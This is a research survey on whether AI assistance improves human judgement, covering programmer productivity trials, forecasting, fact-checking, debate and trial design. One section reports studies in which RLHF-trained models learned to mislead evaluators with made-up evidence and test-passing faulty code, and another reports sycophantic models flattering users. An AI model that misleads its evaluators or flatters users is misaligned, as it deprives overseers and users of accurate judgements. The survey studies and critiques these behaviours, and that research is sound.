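Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did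 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The outcome depended strongly on which was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One team of researchers found both patterns with the same AI accuracy:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
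|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognizing when the AI is wrong. On average, neither explanations nor displayed confidence made a significant difference. The result for displayed confidence is consistent with the dot experiment, where it helped only to the extent that it distinguished the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

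Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI and updates automatically as new ones appear. In the October 2026 version, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone.

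The newer analysis found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave explanations and when the person and the AI did different parts of the task. Both findings come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between those experiments may explain them. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step.

The comparison with people alone matters most for decisions a person has to make, such as whether to leave a job. The comparison with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI, matters when the AI could do the task by itself. Neither analysis pools data on confidence, so they can't show whether people's certainty grew faster than their performance.

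### Designs meant to reduce overreliance

One proposal is for the AI to give evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation, so that users have to think for themselves. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested this on 375 people in Germany. They read 20 facts about each of four individuals and estimated the probability that each earned more than the median income.

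| Help from the AI | Brier score (lower is better) | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Its own probability | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Its probability and the evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence only on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score could be due to chance, partly because each person made only four estimates, but the extra time was clearly not due to chance. In the condition closest to the original proposal, where people could see the evidence on request, only 63% looked at it in every round.

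Kornowicz also describes an experiment by Le and colleagues with the opposite result, in which evidence improved people's estimates of house prices without slowing them down. The task involved only six facts per house, and the screen showed some evidence by default, so the evidence may have been easier to use. In another experiment Kornowicz cites, by Buçinca and colleagues, people saw the AI's recommendation only if they asked for it or after a delay. They followed bad advice less often but were no more accurate than people given ordinary explanations. A design that discourages people from following advice can also make them miss good advice.

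Advice that asks questions may help people no more than advice that states evidence. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, gave 98 people 40 factual claims to judge, with optional advice that the researchers had written in eight styles. People took 18 seconds longer per claim with advice that only asked probing questions than with a plain statement of the key evidence, and the questions did not clearly improve their accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning took 12 seconds longer, but accuracy rose by 22 percentage points after people saw it.

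Confidence rose with all eight styles, including the probing questions. The style people liked most added context around the facts, but it did not clearly improve accuracy. Many disliked being asked questions. Each style appeared with only five claims, so some of the differences between styles may come from the claims.

Cohen and colleagues tried a rule that does not depend on the user's judgement of the AI. It accepts the AI's answer when the most likely option is well ahead of the next, and otherwise keeps the person's answer. Applied afterwards to the visual puzzles, the rule would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. No participants worked under it, so its effect on their effort, confidence and willingness to use the tool is unknown.

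## What users say about a tool compared with what it does

To judge whether a tool helped them, users have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it, which they never saw. Researchers can check users' judgements by measuring how well people do with and without the tool.

### Programmers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this kind, run in early 2025 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen programmers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that task. They completed 246 tasks, mostly using Claude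 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet when AI was allowed.

| | Effect of AI on time taken | A 100-minute task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured effect | +19% | 119 minutes |

The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time. Even at the lower end, the programmers took longer with AI, although they thought it had saved them a fifth of their time.

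The programmers' forecasts for individual tasks matched the actual times fairly well (the correlation was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it). The programmers also logged the actual times themselves, and the researchers compared some of these logs with screen recordings. Estimating the time saved is harder than logging the time just spent from memory, because it requires a comparison with a version of the task that nobody did.

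The recordings show that programmers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking the answers and doing nothing. Some said the work took less effort with AI, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work, though the trial did not test this.

### Later results for programmers

The slowdown was found among experts working on code they knew well, with tools that are now old. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. METR (2026) reports that ten of the original programmers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new participants, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

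METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because programmers kept some of the tasks best suited to AI out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off people who disliked working without AI.

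This argument assumes that programmers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that. But *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the independent analyst TFD (2026), estimated a speedup of 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. Programmers' expectations therefore seem to be somewhat informative, which supports METR's view.

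In a separate survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speedup of three times. On questions about the value of their work, the workers' median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. The speedup can exceed the gain in value because AI makes it quick to do things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for a small dataset.

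Some of the answers were probably too high. Seven people put the increase in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could see published work from two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Only about 2% of the people contacted by email responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer.

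Counting output avoids relying on users' opinions, but it can make a tool look more useful than it is. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic can achieve. Others at METR disagree. In the first trial, programmers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, even though they finished later. Counting lines would have made them look more productive. A 47% increase could explain only a small part of an eightfold rise, but newer tools may lengthen code more.

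### Judging whether an answer is right

Users also have to judge individual answers, often on subjects they know little about. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 301 participants could do this. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some groups saw multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o.

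When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they generally overestimated how reliable the multiple-choice answers were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey.

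A second experiment varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Participants trusted answers with long explanations more than answers with short ones, and trusted answers with no explanation least. But they told right answers from wrong ones no better with long explanations (AUC 0.54) than with none (0.57). A developer who judged explanations by how much users trusted the answers would choose the long ones.

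Wording such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, with less certain wording for less probable answers. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This was a calculation on existing data, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a model that always used matching wording.

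Matching the wording did not help participants answer more questions correctly themselves. Most lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful could still help someone who can decide not to act on it or can ask an expert.

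The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were wrong unusually often (GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its questions right). People who expected the reliability they were used to would have looked overconfident, but that expectation would not explain why they had trouble telling which answers were wrong.

### Clinicians' views of AI Consult

Clinicians at Penda Health liked AI Consult long before the trial of its effect on patients. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) covers the 2024 version, which clinicians started by pressing a button. Its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Of the 42 staff in the interviews and discussions, 20 said the tool added useful information or feedback to their own decisions, and 13 said it prompted steps they might have missed or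 suggested other treatments.

Clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the responses they rated. Yet in the safety review described earlier, the same version gave actively harmful advice in 7.8% of visits. The two figures come from different samples, and clinicians left 69% of responses unrated. Even so, they complained so rarely that they probably failed to notice some bad advice.

One clinician said the tool had improved patient outcomes "significantly" and pointed to the clinics' net promoter score, a measure of patient satisfaction. The score rose from about 74% to 77%, but it doesn't measure health, and there was no comparison group. In a later trial of an automatic version of the tool, Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in treatment failure between patients whose clinicians had it and those whose clinicians did not.

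Clinicians disagreed about whether the tool saved time. Nine thought it could make visits longer, while 13 said it saved them from looking for a colleague to consult. Korom and colleagues found that the median visit was about three minutes longer with the automatic version, though Penda had also asked clinicians to write more of their notes during the visit.

### When approval becomes the training target

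In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If people often approve of wrong answers, this training may make the model's wrong answers more convincing.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. The researchers tried two sources of ratings, general chatbot preferences and judgements of similar arguments. In the second, a model wrote a program, which evaluators had ten minutes to check. Training rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, which imitated how evaluators checked code.

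| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose. After training, the models made up more persuasive evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs they wrote became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own, which faulty programs could pass.

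These results are weaker evidence than they look. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model that predicted the ratings was not given the story at all. Training therefore had almost no way to reward correct answers over ones that only sounded correct.

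They then reran the version with general preferences, using a newer model, the full stories and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy was 72%, up from 49%, and they no longer saw rewards rise while accuracy fell. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but rewards still did not rise as accuracy fell. The original effect therefore depended partly on something besides the missing text, perhaps the older model. They did not repeat the test with human evaluators or rerun the other two versions.

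Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. The faulty experiment also resembles a real situation, in which users rate answers they can't check.

### A preference for flattering answers

Approval can also favour answers that tell people they are right. AI researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on its effects, with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either supported or criticised what they had done.

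People who talked to the supportive model rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, people rated supportive responses 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to the same adviser. Some called the supportive models "objective" or "fair". Participants trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI instead of a person, but its effect on their judgement of the conflict was not clearly smaller. A low trust rating therefore does not mean that advice has had little influence.

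The experiments had no neutral condition, so the difference could come from support making people surer, criticism making them less sure, or both. The researchers also could not know who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in disputes where online forum users had agreed that the person asking was in the wrong. Participants who received support again felt more justified than those who received criticism.

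Flattery does not always raise ratings. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini without added instructions and with instructions to put accuracy first, to be gently agreeable or to be strongly agreeable. When a simulated user argued for wrong answers, the model was right 81.9% of the time with the accuracy-first instructions, 59.6% with no added instructions and 8.7% with the strongly agreeable ones.

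Almost 400 people then used one of the four versions to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails they had written. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but did not clearly prefer the agreeable versions to the unmodified one. The quality of the final emails was similar across all four versions. These tasks had few right or wrong answers, so participants were probably reacting to disagreement rather than accuracy.

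Users may not notice when a chatbot is sycophantic. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. Most could not tell them apart and rated both highly for helpfulness and reliability. When the less sycophantic chatbot disagreed with one participant's mistaken theory about a machine-learning task, the participant still believed the theory and gave that chatbot a low rating for reliability.

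### What users can report well

Users are often the best source on why they don't use a tool. Staff at Penda told Obong’o and colleagues that slow internet delayed the tool's advice, that it sometimes recommended drugs unavailable in Kenya, and that it could mistake a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. Penda could fix such problems without knowing whether the tool improved patients' health. Early users also complained that responses were too long for a busy clinic, so Penda added a summary option. By September, clinicians used the summary on its own in 58% of AI-assisted visits, compared with 9% for the full version.

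Some clinicians consulted the tool only for cases they found difficult. Obong'o and colleagues point out that this misses cases where a clinician is confident but wrong. Usage logs could show that clinicians had not pressed the button, but the interviews helped explain why. Penda made the next version start automatically.

Only users can also report how much effort their work takes. One programmer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. A tool that makes work easier may be worth having even if it saves no time. Reports of trust and enjoyment also help predict whether people will keep using a tool, which matters if the tool is good.

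Better questions can make estimates of benefit more useful, though they remain estimates. METR recommends defining exactly what people should estimate, and surveying managers or productivity researchers rather than the workers themselves. It also asked people how much of their salary they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29%. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the question was hypothetical, and suggests asking it again with a real chance that people will lose access for the month.

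## Tests of AI aids for forecasting, fact-checking and argument

Researchers have also used questions with checkable answers to test AI tools for forecasting, checking claims and weighing arguments, because users' opinions can't show whether a tool helps people reason. Forecasting is the easiest of these to test. Neither the participants nor the AI can look up the answer during the experiment, because nobody knows it yet. Once the event has happened, anyone can check the forecast without a panel of experts.

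Testing AI forecasts on past events gives faster results, but the AI may have learned the answers in training or may find them in a web search. For this reason, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, distrusts several claims that AI matches the best human forecasters. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, it prefers tests on questions that are still open.

### Forecasting with a chatbot

In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked people to forecast six numbers about five weeks ahead, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. They analysed the forecasts of 991 participants, each of whom had one of three chatbots, assigned at random:

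- a good adviser, GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to follow the habits of successful forecasters, such as checking how often similar things have happened before;
- a bad adviser, the same model with instructions to be overconfident and ignore such base rates;
- a control chatbot, an older and weaker model with instructions not to give forecasts at all.

The table shows the average error for individuals and for each group's median forecast. The unit is the standard deviation of the control group's errors, and lower is better.

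| | Individuals, all six questions | Individuals, without the bitcoin question | Median forecast, all six questions | Median forecast, without the bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good adviser | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Bad adviser | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Control chatbot | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

Individuals' errors were 24% smaller with the good adviser than with the control chatbot, and 28% smaller with the bad one. This is odd, because the bad adviser's own forecasts were very inaccurate. When the researchers asked it directly, it overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the good adviser.

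A question about the computing power of the bitcoin network partly explains this. Many participants may have confused computing power with the price of bitcoin and given figures that were far too low, so the bad adviser's inflated numbers helped them. Without that question, the good adviser reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%. The researchers decided to leave it out only after seeing the data.

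A 29% reduction from a bad adviser is still surprising. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a chatbot made people think harder. People may also have had so little idea of the right order of magnitude that almost any specific figure helped. The trial can't separate these explanations, because the control chatbot was both weaker and forbidden to forecast. The trial also had no group without AI, so the researchers acknowledge that people might have done better with no chatbot. Participants answered each of the six questions with a single number instead of probabilities, so the main results don't show whether the advice made them overconfident.

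The review *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) still cites this trial as evidence that AI helps human forecasters, but notes that the trial does not isolate the reason.

### When many people ask the same AI

The median of many forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts, because some people guess too high and others too low. Shared advice can weaken this effect. Suppose the true figure is 100 and three people guess 60, 95 and 150. Their average error is about 32, but the error of their median is only 5. If they all consult an AI that suggests 120, and then guess 115, 120 and 125, their average error falls to 20, but the error of their median rises to 20. People who usually work alone could reasonably praise the tool, while an organisation that relies on their combined forecast would be worse off.

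When the bitcoin question was left out, the bad adviser in the 2024 trial reduced individuals' errors from 0.67 to 0.47 but raised the error of the median forecast from 0.15 to 0.28. With all six questions included, it improved the median forecast as well. Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that the trial does not clearly show how AI affects the accuracy of a crowd, which is fair because leaving out one question reverses the result.

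*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites a study in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but the crowd less accurate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that AI is a new kind of social influence, because many people can privately consult the same authoritative source without realising that their opinions are no longer independent.

Using different AIs may not make forecasts much more independent. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts. The best combinations of models included accurate ones that tended to make different mistakes.

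### Newer forecasting experiments

Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) compared groups with and without AI in *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*. Groups of four or five baseball fans had four and a half minutes to discuss an upcoming game in a text chat. For each question, a randomly chosen half of the groups had an AI agent that followed the conversation, searched the web for facts the group seemed to need, and posted them without being asked.

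Groups with the agent picked the winning team 76.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% for groups without it (p = 0.050). On a finer measure that also counted the winning margin, their error was 25% lower. But the agent did not help groups predict the total number of runs. The estimated effect was slightly harmful, though the interval was wide enough to include a moderate benefit. The researchers suggest that participants were too poor at this task for extra facts to help.

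Three of the four researchers work for Unanimous AI, which makes agents of this kind. Software produced the groups' forecasts by estimating from the chat how strongly each person supported each option and averaging these estimates. The groups did not state probabilities themselves, so an error in reading the chat would affect the results. The agent could search the whole web and may have found betting odds or experts' predictions. If so, showing everyone the odds might have worked just as well.

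Schumann and colleagues describe an earlier study of a simpler agent in which 85% of participants thought the agent's information had strengthened their group's decisions. That study did not properly test whether the decisions were more accurate.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 78 people, in teams of three, forecast real events listed on Polymarket, a prediction market. Some teams had access to a language model. Ming then sorted the people with AI by how they had used it. The table gives their Brier scores (lower is better).

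| | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |

Ming concludes that the benefit depends on how people use AI, and that curious and intellectually humble people use it best. But nobody assigned people to a style of use. The two most striking results also come from only nine people each, who may have belonged to as few as three teams. The 95% interval for people without AI (0.144 to 0.150) is surprisingly narrow, given that each team answered only ten randomly drawn questions. Ming calls the findings preliminary and is preparing a larger study.

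A fairer test compares everyone who had AI with everyone who did not. The average score across the three styles is about 0.136, only slightly better than the 0.147 of people without AI and much worse than the AI's own score. A separate group used a model that asked questions and withheld answers. It did not improve accuracy, and users rated their satisfaction with it at one or two out of ten.

People now have less to add to an AI's forecast than they did in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts. Professionals also still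 beat the AI systems in the January to April 2026 tournament covered by Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. For an ordinary user, the more relevant comparison is with the public, whose median member Metaculus reports is a worse forecaster than language models. A trial that compares people with and without an assistant should therefore also report how the assistant does alone. Otherwise, readers may credit the collaboration with a gain that people could have exceeded by copying the AI.

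### Fact checks on news headlines

Researchers testing fact-checking aids need claims that they already know to be true or false. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. The researchers randomly assigned people in each group to see no fact checks, see checks written by humans, see checks by ChatGPT 3.5, or choose whether to see ChatGPT's checks.

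ChatGPT correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false. It did much worse on the true ones, labelling three as true, four as false and 13 as unsure. A developer could have made the tool sound excellent by reporting only that it caught 90% of false headlines.

The researchers' main measure was discernment, the percentage of true headlines that people believed minus the percentage of false ones. Human fact checks raised it by 18.1 points (95% interval 12.0 to 24.0). With ChatGPT's checks, it was 4.5 points lower than with no fact checks, a difference that could be due to chance (−10.0 to 0.9). Human checks also raised discernment in sharing by 9.0 points, while ChatGPT's checks barely changed it.

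In this invented example, one tool makes people doubt everything, and the other helps them tell true claims from false ones. A study has to score true and false claims separately to distinguish these effects.

| | Believe true headlines | Believe false headlines | Discernment | Right judgements if 90% of headlines are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 60% |
| Tool that spreads doubt | 40% | 20% | 20 points | 44% |
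| Tool that informs | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 70% |

The tool that spreads doubt would look best in a study that used only false headlines, because it halves belief in them. The discernment scores show that people using it are no better at telling true headlines from false ones, and the last column shows that they would be wrong more often than people with no tool in a setting where most headlines are true. An experiment in which half the headlines are false would miss this, because people would be right 60% of the time with that tool or with no tool.

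In the experiment, human fact checks raised belief in true headlines by about 16 points and had little effect on belief in false ones. ChatGPT did best on the false headlines, where even human checks changed little, and was least informative on the true ones, where human checks helped most. Its checks also did some harm, lowering belief by 12.8 points for true headlines it called false and raising belief by 9.1 points for false headlines it was unsure about. These groups contained only four and two headlines respectively, so other headlines might give different results.

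Giving people the option to see ChatGPT's checks of headlines had almost no overall effect on how well they judged which headlines to believe. Those who chose to look were more likely to believe false headlines, even ones ChatGPT had correctly labelled as false. They may have looked up headlines they already found plausible, so this doesn't show that the checks misled them. Usage data could therefore be misleading without a control group.

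ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model and often replied that it had no information about an event. A current model that can search the web would probably confirm many more of the true headlines. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses the data to test a different approach, in which people and the AI judge each headline separately and a rule combines their answers. This protects people's judgements from bad advice. It could suit a platform that has to decide which posts to label, but is less useful to a reader who wants to know what to believe.

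### Judging a debate between AIs

Other researchers have tested whether people judge disputed claims better after reading a debate between two AIs than after hearing from one. AI safety researchers proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Studies usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer the researchers assigned it, whether right or wrong.

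Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran such experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two claims about a little-known development in science or technology, for example that an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or that it involved a test flight. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of each group started with a false belief about the general topic. The AI in both conditions was Claude Opus 4.5.

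Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate on the claim, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group. The debate group had more room to improve because it started lower. The groups finished about nine points apart, which could be due to chance if each had 80 to 90 people, as seems likely judging by the percentages.

When the researchers combined individual judgements in a vote that gave more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after).

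High-confidence judgements were right more often. Taken together, people who had read a debate alone and people who were about to discuss it were right in 61.3% of their judgements, and in 75.0% of those they made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. But they did not report their confidence as a probability, so the result can't show whether they were overconfident.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy for claims about COVID-19. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. In both conditions they started with the right answer in about 64% of sessions, so those who started out right switched about 13% of the time after a debate and 36% of the time after consultancy. Debate also improved the match between confidence and accuracy, and reduced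 overconfidence among people sceptical of the scientific consensus.

Beating consultancy is a low standard for a product, because an ordinary assistant normally tries to give the right answer. In the study by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 chose the right claim 84.8% of the time before seeing any debate, and Gemini 3 Flash did so 92.9% of the time. Someone who copied either model's answer would have done far better than the people who read debates. Debate is meant for cases where nobody can be sure the AI is trying to be truthful, which would make copying its answer dangerous. For everyday questions, a debate tool should also have to beat a straight answer from a good model.

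Developers can't substitute AI models for human participants, either. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. A developer couldn't have predicted from either result how much people would gain.

### How the field judges its own products

All of these experiments compared people's answers with an answer key, so they measured accuracy, the third of the five levels. The question about sharing headlines comes closest to measuring behaviour, but it recorded only what people said they would do. None measured whether anyone was better off as a result.

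Organisations that promote reasoning tools often rely on judges instead of tests. In 2026 the Future of Life Foundation (FLF) held a competition for ways of using AI to build reliable, reusable collections of knowledge on difficult questions. The three cases were the origin of COVID-19, whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, and whether eggs are good for people. Individual prizes ranged from $5,000 to $50,000, and by October FLF had announced more than $200,000 in awards.

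The competition's *Judging Criteria* start with "epistemic uplift", meaning whether an entry helps a thoughtful person reason better about the case. Judges had to consider whether each entry was meaningfully better than what existing AI research tools produce, faithful to the evidence, and open about uncertainty. They were also instructed to try each tool on a question that interested them instead of just reading about it.

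These criteria are sensible for choosing promising projects, but they do not require any measurement of users' answers or decisions. A judge who tries a tool knows which entry it is and has to guess how well they would have reasoned without it. Programmers in METR's first trial got a similar comparison wrong. The awards are therefore evidence of what the judges thought of the entries, but whether the tools improve anyone's reasoning remains untested.

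FLF's own account of the COVID-19 case shows how hard it is to judge reasoning by its appearance. In a $100,000 debate in 2024, two people argued for more than 15 hours about whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory, and both expert judges favoured animal origin. Six independent analyses of the same evidence, all using explicit probabilities, reached results spanning 23 orders of magnitude. At least some of them must be badly wrong, even though laying out every step makes an argument easier to inspect. The losing side said the format favoured the debater who had memorised more about the topic, so even careful judges may reward something other than the better case.

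Other work in the field discusses what good tools would look like. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose in a Google paper, *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, that AI systems that shape what people know should have to demonstrate competence and make their claims checkable. The paper is a framework for future evaluation and reports no trial with users.

Forethought expects that as AI takes over more of the work of building reasoning aids, the main obstacles will be getting people to adopt the right ones and working out which ones are right. It recommends getting early versions into use even if they are not yet very good, so that people become familiar with them and developers get feedback from real use. It warns that a mediocre tool could win people's trust early and then be hard to replace, but argues that some tool will get this advantage anyway, so cautious developers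 shouldn't leave it to others. This is reasonable, but feedback from users will reveal slow software and confusing screens more reliably than it reveals wrong beliefs. Forethought also suggests that organisations with little money could publish evaluations of other people's tools, which may cost less than building their own.

Builders can reply that many of the most important questions have no known answers to test a tool against, or won't have them until it is too late to matter. Forethought thinks tools for such questions can still become fairly useful by relying on the generally sensible judgement of the underlying models. It expects the lack of known answers to become a serious problem when developers try to make the tools excellent.

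The reply is strong for the origin of COVID-19, where researchers cannot yet count how many users reached the truth. It is weaker for the collider, which FLF calls "essentially a closed case". Even open disputes contain many facts that researchers can check, such as whether a summary describes a cited study's findings correctly. FLF could have tested whether readers got more of these facts right with a winning entry than with an ordinary AI research tool. A bad result would be a strong reason to doubt that the entry leads people to the right conclusion about COVID-19, though a good result would not prove that it does.

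## How to design a trial of an AI reasoning aid

Suppose a group of foundations wants to know whether an AI reasoning aid would improve its analysts' funding recommendations. Each proposal depends on an event that the grant cannot affect. For example, one applicant wants $100,000 to train nurses to give a new vaccine. The training will be useful only if the health ministry approves the vaccine within six months. An analyst estimates the probability of approval and then recommends funding or declining the project. The aid is a language model that reads the proposal, searches the web, and gives its own probability with reasons.

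The foundations value useful training at $250,000. They gain $150,000 from a grant if the ministry approves the vaccine and lose $100,000 if it doesn't, so funding is worthwhile when the probability of approval is above 40% (100/(100 + 150)). Most real funding decisions are more complicated, but this example is useful because the ministry's decision becomes public even if nobody funds the project. Researchers can therefore score every forecast and value every recommendation.

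### What to settle before the start

The organisers should write down four things before they recruit anyone:

- The decision is whether to recommend funding a proposal of this kind.
- The users are analysts with at least a year's experience, who work separately from each other.
- The comparison is between analysts who have the aid and analysts who have only their usual tools.
- The primary measure is each analyst's average Brier score over 40 proposals, and the smallest difference worth detecting is 0.02.

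Correcting a probability that was off by 14 percentage points improves a forecaster's expected score by about 0.02. The main secondary measure is the dollar value of the recommendations, which is closer to what the foundations care about but depends heavily on luck and on the few proposals near the 40% threshold.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines drawn from several fields, recommends choosing one primary measure and registering the plan publicly before collecting data. Otherwise researchers can pick whichever measure looks best. If they tested a useless tool on 20 unrelated measures at the 5% significance level, they would have a 64% chance of getting at least one significant result.

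### What to compare the aid with

The control group should work as analysts normally do, with search engines, databases and perhaps a general chatbot. A foundation considering buying the aid needs to know whether it is better than what its staff already use, and a trial that banned all AI in the control group would only show whether AI helps.

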